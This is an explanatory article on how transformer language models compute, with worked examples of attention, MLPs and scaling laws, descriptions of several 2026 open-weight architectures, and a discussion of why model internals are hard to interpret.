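# Transformers: how they work and why their internals are hard to interpret

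## What is a neural network, and in what sense is it opaque?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of many copies of a simple unit, the artificial neuron, and its behaviour depends on a second, much larger set of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts. Neural networks recognise faces, transcribe speech and predict the shapes of proteins. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Nearly all of today's large language models share one basic design, the transformer. The people who build these models can inspect every number in them but still struggle to say what most of the numbers mean. A research field called mechanistic interpretability works on this problem.

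### Neurons, layers and directions

An artificial neuron resembles a brain cell only loosely. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. With inputs of 1, 2 and 0.5, weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, and a bias of 0.2, the sum is 0.5 − 2 + 1 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the neuron outputs 0. If the middle input drops from 2 to 0.5, the sum becomes 1.2 and the neuron outputs 1.2; researchers would say that the neuron now fires. The weights and biases, together called the parameters, stay the same for every input once training has ended. The numbers that the network computes as it processes an input are its activations,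 and they differ from one input to the next.

Neurons that read the same inputs side by side form a layer, and their outputs serve as the inputs of the next layer. Without f, stacking layers would gain nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With it, even a tiny network can do things that no single weighted sum can. A standard example is "exclusive or": output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Two neurons and a final sum are enough:

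A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = A − 2B

If one input is on, A is 1 and B is 0, and the output is 1. If both are on, A is 2 and B is 1, and the output is 0. Nine numbers specify this network (counting the zero biases), and its parts are easy to describe. A counts the inputs that are on, and B is active only when both are on.

Language models are larger. GPT-2 XL, an early one from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) puts the number of parameters in large models in the billions or even trillions. A transformer also has parts that the plain network above lacks, mainly attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer updates by addition. These parts are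 still built from sums, products and a few fixed functions.

A list of numbers, such as the activations of one layer, is a vector, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) compares this to longitude and latitude. Just as two numbers give a location on the globe, several thousand numbers give a word's location in an imaginary "word space", where "cat" is near "dog". These vectors can be added and subtracted. For example, the vector for Paris, minus the vector for France, plus the vector for Italy, is approximately the vector for Rome.

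Neural networks operate on vectors mainly through the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. For vectors of fixed length, the dot product is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is wider than that. The weighted sum inside a neuron is the dot product of its inputs and its weights, so, apart from the bias, whether the neuron fires depends on how far the input vector extends in the direction of the weight vector.

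People can also pick out directions that don't correspond to any single neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a network with three neurons. A researcher runs it on material about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point defines a candidate "cat" direction. The dot product of (0.8, 0, 0.35) with itself is about 0.76. An activation half as long in the same direction scores 0.38, and (0, 0.9, 0) scores 0, as would any activation of the middle neuron alone. (A careful researcher would first subtract the average over texts unrelated to cats, because otherwise the direction might only represent "English prose".) The arithmetic works whether a concept corresponds to one neuron or to a blend of many, and which of these is true in real models is a contested empirical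 question.

### How the weights get their values

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that comes next. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

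The comparison produces a number called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network, after processing the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss at that position is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. It would be 0 at a probability of 1, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.61 at 0.01, so the loss is highest when the network gives nearly all its probability to wrong tokens. A network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 at every position, which is roughly the loss at the start of training.

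Gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting the weights. For each weight, the training software calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the slope for a weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the software subtracts 0.02 from the weight. It updates all the weights at once using one batch of text, then repeats the process for a great many more batches.

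Backpropagation computes the slope for every weight in one backward sweep, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. It starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to derive each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it. Finding billions of slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take billions of runs per step.

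The training procedure doesn't take into account what an activation stands for. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so training keeps a change to a weight if it improves them, whether or not it makes the network's internals better organized. Companies usually then train the model on instructions and on ratings of its answers, but this also works by making small automatic adjustments towards a better score.

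Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens* (2026), printing a model of 200 billion parameters, the size it gives for OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 14-point type would fill 46 square miles of paper, about enough to cover San Francisco. People chose the architecture, the training text and the loss, but they didn't choose the value of any particular weight, and none of the weights has a label. For this reason, Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes the models as grown rather than built, as Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*.

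It is fair to call neural networks opaque, though the word can suggest more mystery than there is. Engineers know the whole training procedure and every multiplication the model performs when it runs. They lack an intermediate explanation of how that arithmetic produces the model's behaviour. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) likens the situation to the early steam engine, which people built and ran long before thermodynamics explained it.

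Ordinary software has a readable middle level, the source code, between the programmer's goal and the machine instructions. A bank's program might contain the line "if balance < 0 then fee = 35". Its author chose the names "balance" and "fee", and a colleague can read the line and see what it is for. A compiler then turns the source code into a binary, a string of machine instructions without those names, and someone who has only the binary must reverse engineer it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, a founder of the field, compares a network's parameters to such a binary and its architecture to the machine that executes it. He thinks the analogy is deep, but in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* he also points out a difference. A programmer goes from a goal to source code and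 then to a binary, whereas training goes straight from an objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between.

That gap is a reason to be a little cautious about the analogy. Someone who takes apart a bank's binary knows that a readable original once existed, but no one can be sure that a network has a readable equivalent. Its weights may contain a compact procedure, as the nine numbers for "exclusive or" do, or a mass of overlapping rules of thumb that nobody could write down briefly.

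### Everything visible and still not understood

People call AI systems opaque for several reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they have different remedies.

One kind of opacity is secrecy. A company may withhold a model's weights, so outsiders can only send the model text and read its replies. Some developers publish their weights, which removes this kind of opacity.

Another source of opacity is lack of expertise. A judge or a patient may be unable to follow how a program reached its decision even when they have its code. The remedy is education, or an expert who can explain the decision.

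A transformer is opaque in the sense that even an expert with its weights, and all the time and computing power she wants, cannot make sense of much of it. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) points out that researchers studying a neural network, unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, can record every neuron at the same time, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. Yet when Anthropic's researchers looked at single neurons in a small language model, they found one whose purpose they could not identify, even though they could see precisely when it fired. It was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

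Researchers can look inside a neural network, so the old phrase "black box" fits poorly, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could open one. Size alone can't fully explain why networks are opaque. A telephone directory holds millions of numbers and confuses nobody, because everyone knows what an entry means.

A model can be opaque in more than one way. OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights secret from the public, and its own staff find them hard to understand. A law that forced OpenAI to publish the weights would end the secrecy but would not make them easier to understand, although more people could then work on the problem.

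### What it would mean to interpret a network

Researchers use the word "interpret" for at least three achievements, and success at one of them need not bring the others. The "exclusive or" network is small enough to show why. Here is a second network for the same task:

C = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), D = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = C + D

On the four possible pairs of zeros and ones it gives the same answers as the network with A and B.

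The most practical sense of the word is predicting what the model will do. Someone who had tried all four pairs could predict either network's output on those pairs perfectly without looking inside. But given 2 and 0, which no test covered, the network with A and B outputs 0 while the network with C and D outputs 2. Tests of a language model leave out nearly all possible inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens. This is a large part of why people who worry about AI safety want more than a record of good behaviour in tests.

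Interpreting can also mean naming what a part represents, as in "B is active when both inputs are on". Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes how researchers found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized model, that became active when the input mentioned or pictured the Golden Gate Bridge. When they artificially increased that activity, the model's replies began to dwell on the bridge. Asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The intervention is good evidence that the name is accurate, and better evidence than a list of inputs that activate the neurons. But it is little evidence of how the model normally uses that activity to answer questions. Some features may also have no suitable name. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that a feature, the usual term for whatever property a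 network represents, may on a broad definition be something humans cannot interpret.

The most demanding sense is giving the algorithm. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering networks from their learned weights down to algorithms that a human can follow. For the network with A and B, the algorithm is "count the ones, and take off two if there are two". For the network with C and D, it is "take the difference and ignore its sign". Each description explains all four answers and the odd results for 2 and 0. A language model's weights already specify its computation exactly, so a complete description is easy to get, but researchers want one that is short enough to follow and still gets the important behaviour right. They disagree about how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

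In October 2026, specialists disagreed sharply about how much of a transformer's computation people can read in any of these senses, and whether the rest is hard to read because of how the networks work or because the tools are poor. Hindustan Times reported that Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire blamed most of the apparent opacity on bad tools and a failure of imagination, while Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, doubted that understanding some of what a neuron does could guarantee a complete picture.

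## What does a transformer compute, step by step?

To predict the next token in "The capital of France is", a transformer starts with a row of vectors, one per token, and modifies them through a series of layers. It then makes its prediction from the last vector in the row, the one at "is". Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. Later models have replaced almost every part but kept the overall design, so the original is still the best place to start.

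### From text to vectors

A tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed list. One way to build the list is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text. If "l" and "o" often stand side by side, "lo" joins the list, and later "lo" and "w" may merge into "low". Common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several. Vaswani and colleagues used this method for English and German, with a list of about 37,000 entries. The network receives only each token's number in the list, so it has no direct access to spelling.

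The model then looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. The table has one row per token in the vocabulary, and training sets its values along with the other weights. In the base model of 2017, each row had 512 numbers. This length, called the model's width, stays the same through all the layers. Our sentence becomes five vectors of 512 numbers, assuming each word is one token. At this stage, "France" has the same vector as in any other sentence.

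The vectors also need some mark of word order. Attention takes weighted averages, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so an attention head at "is" would otherwise give the same output for "The France of capital is". Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding, made of sines and cosines of the token's position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)), PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

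Here pos is the position, d is the width, and i numbers the pairs of entries. The first pair repeats about every 6 tokens, and the slowest repeats after nearly 63,000. "Attention Is All You Need" chose this scheme in the hope that it would make relative positions easy to learn, because shifting by a fixed number of tokens changes the vector in the same linear way from any starting position. Learned position vectors gave nearly identical results.

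### Attention

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, and the values are what it copies from them. For a given position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with each key, turns the results into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values. For all positions at once, the formula is

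Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

This is easy to work by hand if queries and keys have only two entries. Suppose the head is at the third token, "of", with the query (1, 1), and that the keys of "The", "capital" and "of" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The dot products are 1, 1 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, whose exponentials are 2.03, 2.03 and 4.11, and dividing those by their total, 8.17, gives weights of about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the values are (4, 0), (0, 8) and (2, 2), the head outputs

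0.25 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 8) + 0.50 × (2, 2) = (2, 3)

If the third key were (2, 2) instead, its dot product would be 4 and its weight about 0.81. The other two weights would fall to about 0.10 each, even though those tokens had not changed. So a small attention weight may mean only that another token scored higher.

This calculation leaves out "France" and "is" because they come after "of". A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Training covers all positions at once, so without the mask the model could get the answer for "of" by copying it from the next position. If "capital" had the same query, it would attend to only the first two tokens, with weights of 0.5 each, and the output would be (2, 4).

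Dividing by √d_k matters more in real heads than in this small one. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so with 64 entries its size is typically around 8. Scores of 8 and 0 give weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. At that point the softmax barely responds to small changes in the scores, so the gradients through it are almost zero. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the scores to 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this effect explained why unscaled dot products did worse with long keys, but they did not show it.

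One head produces one average per position, which can blur different pieces of information together. To predict "Paris", the model presumably needs to bring both "capital" and "France" to the position of "is". A single head with half its weight on each would deliver a mixture of their values, computed with the same value matrix. Two heads can fetch them separately and process them differently. The base model of 2017 had eight heads in each attention sublayer, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Each head's vectors had only 64 entries, so the eight together took about as much computation as one head of full width. The model joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix. This is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the eight results, so researchers can study each head's contribution separately. Vaswani and colleagues found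 that the heads had learned different tasks, some apparently related to syntax.

### The MLP

After attention, each position's vector passes through the MLP, which has the same weights at every position. The original form uses the ReLU from the last section:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

W₁ expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ brings the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 intermediate numbers is the activation of one neuron. Row i of W₂ contains the weights that connect neuron i to the output, so the formula can also be written neuron by neuron:

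MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₀₄₈v₂₀₄₈ + b₂

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its row of W₂. Everything a neuron contributes is its activation times one fixed vector. Suppose the width is 2, and a neuron has input weights (1, −1), no bias and the output vector (0.5, 2). For x = (3, 1) its activation is 2 and it contributes (1, 4). For x = (6, 2) its activation is 4 and it contributes (2, 8), which is twice as long and points the same way. For x = (1, 3) it contributes nothing.

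Newer models mostly use a gated version. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) gives the most common one, SwiGLU, which it credits to Shazeer, as

y = (Swish(xW_gate) ⊙ (xW_up)) W_down

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of ReLU. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights. One gives a gate value g, the other gives a value u, and the activation is Swish(g) × u. With g = 2 and u = 3 the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. With g = 2 and u = −3 it is about −5.3, so a gated neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it, which a ReLU neuron can't. With g = −6 the gate is almost shut and the activation is close to zero for any moderate u.

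Each neuron still adds its activation times one row of W_down to the output, but the input side is harder to describe. A ReLU neuron fires when the input extends far enough in one direction, whereas a SwiGLU neuron's activation is roughly the product of two such measurements, g and u. The activation can also be large and positive when g is slightly negative and u is very negative.

### The residual stream

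The outputs of attention and the MLP don't replace the vector at a position. The model adds them to it:

x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

(Attention(x) also depends on the vectors at earlier positions.) The running total is called the residual stream. At "is" it starts as the embedding of "is" plus a position vector, and each head and each neuron in each layer then adds something. Ignoring normalisation, the final vector is exactly the sum of all these contributions. This helps in interpreting the model, because one can work out how much of the total came from a particular head. But it doesn't explain why the head contributed what it did, since that depends on the sum of everything before it.

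The additions are there because deep networks are hard to train without them. In a stack of layers with no additions, the slope that backpropagation computes for an early weight is roughly a product with one factor for each later layer. Over 60 layers, factors of 0.8 shrink the slope to about 1.5 millionths of its original size, and factors of 1.2 grow it more than 50,000-fold. If each layer adds its output to its input, each factor is 1 plus the slope of the layer's own contribution. A layer that contributes little has a factor near 1, so the slope passes through almost unchanged. Each layer also needs to learn only an adjustment to its input, rather than reproduce everything that later layers need.

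Repeated addition can still make the vectors grow, so transformers also normalise them to keep the next component's inputs in a similar range. The original model used layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Many current models use a simpler form, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and applies a learned scale. The root mean square of (6, 8, 0, 0) is 5, so RMSNorm gives (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) before the learned scale, and it gives the same result for (60, 80, 0, 0).

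Vaswani and colleagues normalised the stream itself after every addition. Most later models normalise only the copy that goes into each attention or MLP block, x ← x + MLP(Norm(x)), and leave the stream as a plain sum. But the effect of each contribution on the next block depends on the size of the total. If a head adds the same vector in two sentences, it will have half the influence in the sentence where the stream has twice the magnitude.

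### From the last vector to a token

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by an output matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the final vector is that token's raw score, or logit. Vaswani and colleagues reused the embedding table as the output matrix, up to a scale factor. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary contained only "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 5, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

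Each logit is a dot product with the residual stream, which is a sum of contributions, so every contribution directly adds a term to each logit, apart from rescaling by a final normalisation step. If a neuron adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" and nothing to the others, it multiplies the odds of "Paris" against any other token by e, or about 2.7.

To generate more than one token, software picks the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It picks either the most probable token or a random one, chosen in proportion to the probabilities.

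### Where the parts came from

Most of these parts were already in use by 2017. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 for machine translation, as an addition to a recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a single vector from each word to the next, so information from early words tends to fade. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes attention as a remedy for this memory loss, because it let the translating network draw on every word of the source sentence directly. Bahdanau's version scored each pair of positions with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product, which is faster and takes less memory in practice because it reduces to matrix multiplication.

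Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual connections in 2015 to train much deeper image-recognition networks. Self-attention, or attention within a single text, also existed before the transformer, but it was nearly always used alongside recurrence. The transformer removed the recurrence in 2017. The survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the lack of both recurrence and convolution (the sliding filters of image networks) the architecture's most impressive point. Within a layer, the computation for one position no longer depended on first finishing the one before it, so the training software could process a whole text in parallel.

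The original transformer had two stacks of six layers each. The encoder processed the source sentence without a causal mask, and the decoder produced the translation with one. Each decoder layer also had an additional attention step, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder. Models such as GPT-2 keep only the decoder, without this additional step, which is the design described above.

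### An open-weight model of 2026

Open-weight models show best what current transformers look like inside, because anyone can download their weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good example because its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes its design in detail. The model has 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion, or about 3%, to process any one token. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing V4-Pro out of its paid service in favour of the newer V4.1-Flash.

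The small active share comes from a mixture of experts. In place of one MLP, each layer has 384 smaller ones, the routed experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A router, a small learned matrix followed by a fixed function, gives each routed expert a score for the current token, and only the six with the highest scores run. The layer weights their outputs by the scores and adds them to the shared expert's output. Suppose there were four routed experts with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the layer used the top two. Rescaled to add up to 1, the two highest scores become weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the routed part of the output would be 0.6 times the first expert's output plus 0.4 times the third's. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed rule based only on the token's number in the vocabulary picks the experts instead. Mixtures of experts are older than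 the transformer, and one of the translation systems that Vaswani and colleagues outscored was a mixture of experts.

Each expert is a SwiGLU MLP with 3,072 neurons. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the model has about 72 million of these neurons, compared with 307,200 in GPT-2 XL. About 1.3 million of the 72 million run for any one token. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so despite their name, there may be no expert that handles geography, for example. The router also adds a discontinuity that the 2017 design lacked. When a small change in the input moves an expert from sixth place to seventh, that expert's whole contribution disappears.

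DeepSeek-V4-Pro encodes token positions with rotary position embedding, which groups entries of a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle is 30 degrees per position, a query (1, 0) at position 5 and a key (1, 0) at position 3 end up 60 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.5. The dot product is the same at positions 105 and 103, because position affects it only through the distance between the tokens. DeepSeek rotates only the last 64 of the 512 entries in each query and key, so the other 448 compare content regardless of distance.

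Each attention layer has 128 heads with separate queries, but all of them share one set of keys and values, and the same vector serves as both key and value. This greatly reduces what the model has to store about earlier tokens. It also means that the heads of a layer differ mainly in their queries and in how the output matrices use the result. In the head worked out above, using the keys as values would mean averaging the keys, which gives (0.75, 0.75).

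The model saves more by merging tokens. Some layers merge the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry, and a small scoring network then selects 1,024 entries for each query. A text of a million tokens has 250,000 such entries. The layers in between merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries, roughly 7,800 for the same text. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens unmerged, so merging hardly matters for a sentence as short as "The capital of France is". In a long document, though, a large attention weight may point to a blend of many tokens rather than a single word.

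Another change lets a head contribute almost nothing. Ordinary softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must output a weighted average of the value vectors even if no token is relevant. DeepSeek adds a learned constant for each head, called an attention sink, to the denominator, so the weights add up to less than 1. In the worked example, a constant of 8.17 would double the denominator, halve every weight, and shrink the output from (2, 3) to (1, 1.5).

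Even the residual stream has changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps four vectors of width 7,168 at each position, and each layer updates them by

X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

Here X holds the four vectors, A blends them into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output over the four, and B mixes the four with one another. The entries of B are never negative, and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1, so the mixing can't amplify the stream. DeepSeek found that without this constraint, training was often unstable once many layers were stacked. The final state is still a sum of contributions, but because all three matrices depend partly on the input, the coefficients in the sum differ from one text to another. This makes the contributions harder to track than in the original design.

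### Other designs in use

Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, reduces the computation needed for attention in a different way. According to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, it has 93 layers, a width of 7,168 and 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token. Of the 93 layers, 69 use linear attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that these layers keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each new token, instead of comparing that token with every previous one.

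The simplest linear attention leaves out the exponential and uses the dot products themselves as weights. In the worked example these are 1, 1 and 2, and the weighted sum of the values is (4, 0) + (0, 8) + 2 × (2, 2) = (8, 12). The same result can be reached without keeping the individual tokens. For each token, multiply every entry of its key by every entry of its value, which gives a small table of numbers, and add up the tables:

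- "The": (4, 0) and (0, 0)
- "capital": (0, 0) and (0, 8)
- "of": (2, 2) and (2, 2)
- total: (6, 2) and (2, 10)

Multiplying the total by the query (1, 1) adds its two rows and gives (8, 12) again. Dividing this by the sum of the weights, 4, gives (2, 3), which matches the softmax result only because of the numbers in this example. The memory has four entries however long the text is. All the tokens share those entries, so with enough tokens the layer can no longer recover each value separately. The version in Kimi K3 also lets old content fade and corrects what the memory already holds for a similar key before adding to it.

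Kimi K3's other 24 attention layers use softmax over the entire preceding text. They store a compressed vector for each token and compute the keys and values from it, a method called multi-head latent attention. A gate that depends on the input then scales the attention output before it returns to the residual stream. In a controlled comparison on a different model, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) found that such a gate raised the average benchmark score slightly, from 49.86 to 50.33.

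Kimi K3 has no position vectors or rotations. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that he knows of no earlier frontier model that did without them in every layer. Word order can still affect the computation through the linear layers, which update their memory token by token, and to a small extent through the causal mask, because later positions can attend to more tokens.

Kimi K3's expert layers are larger and sparser than DeepSeek's. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper about running the model faster, describes how the router picks 16 of 896 routed experts. The router adds a correction to each expert's score when choosing experts, but uses the uncorrected scores to compute their weights. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a much smaller model, explains that the training software adjusts such corrections so that all experts get a similar amount of work. Kimi K3 compresses each token's vector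 from 7,168 to 3,584 numbers before the routed experts process it, while two shared experts work on the full vector. Its neurons use a variant of SwiGLU that levels off, so that no activation can exceed 100. DeepSeek limits its neurons to about the same range by cutting off large values, which it found helped keep training stable.

Kimi K3 also changes the residual stream. In the standard design, every layer receives the plain sum of everything before it. Kimi K3 instead computes softmax weights over the outputs of earlier parts of the network, so a later layer can draw more on some than on others. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of software for running such models, describes how this works across blocks of 12 layers. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, and describes the improvement as small but consistent.

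Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* is more conventional. Most of its attention layers use a sliding window, so they attend only to recent tokens, while a few attend to the whole context.

| Model | Layers | Width | Total parameters | Active per token | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | all on merged tokens, either 4 or 128 at a time |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 linear, 24 full |
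| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 70 | 6,144 | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 60 sliding-window, 10 full |

Other model families mix these layers in different proportions. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, which has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H, which has only four self-attention layers and 24 Mamba-2 layers. Mamba-2 layers also keep a fixed-size memory. Whether this version of Nemotron-H counts as a transformer depends on how broadly one defines the term.

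The designs are still changing quickly. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, 12 points behind the closed Claude Opus 5.5 on its index. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Raschka reports that this version keeps the 69 linear-attention layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. DeepSeek's newer model returns to an encoder and a decoder, though both now have a causal mask. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 20 layers of each, and most tokens of the user's prompt skip most of the decoder's computation. As a result, about 8 billion parameters are active for each token the model reads, and 16 billion for each token it writes.

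## Why do transformers predict so well, and why do they cost so much?

Transformers predict well because they can learn from huge amounts of text on parallel hardware, and because their predictions have kept improving as developers added parameters and data. Most of their cost comes from that growth in size and from heavy use. Their architecture also makes longer text more expensive to process. DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges tokens to try to reduce this expense, and Kimi K3 uses linear attention.

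### Parallel training

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 successive steps, however many processors are available. Training can process several texts in parallel, but memory limits how many fit when the texts are long. In a transformer, the number of successive steps during training depends only on the number of layers. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at the same time.

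The design also shortens the path between distant words. In a recurrent network, information from the first token has to survive 999 updates to affect the state at the thousandth. In a transformer, one attention head can copy it there in one step. Backpropagation follows the same paths in reverse, and Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make connections between distant words easier to learn.

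Transformers still write one token at a time, so the parallel advantage applies only to training and to reading the user's prompt.

Vaswani and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's wording overlaps with human translations. Their larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs and scored 28.4 from English to German, about 2 points above the best earlier result, which came from an ensemble (several networks that pool their predictions). The smaller base model trained in 12 hours and scored 27.3, also above the ensemble's 26.4. Its training used about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the ensemble.

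Two years earlier, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) had reported 7 to 10 days of training for a recurrent model on the same set of 4.5 million sentence pairs. The hardware differed, so the operation counts make a fairer comparison than training times. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported a score of 29.3 after 85 minutes on 16 machines. The *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) still included a recurrent translator to represent other applications of recurrent networks, although it was less accurate than the transformer.

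A translation score doesn't show which feature of the design helped, but a comparison by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives some evidence. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the most common recurrent networks, on the same text with the same context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. We would expect this pattern if the transformers' advantage came from their direct links to earlier positions.

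### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss on new text depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

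L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. It gives a loss of 2.83 for 100 million parameters and 2.38 for a billion. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the true token rises from about 5.9% to 9.3%. Each further tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 0.84.

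The loss followed similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050. These exponents are small. By the compute law, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, the laws were influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use cheap small models to predict how an expensive large one will perform. This matters because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. (Why the loss follows a power law is less clear. One proposal links it to superposition, the packing of more features into a vector than it has dimensions.)

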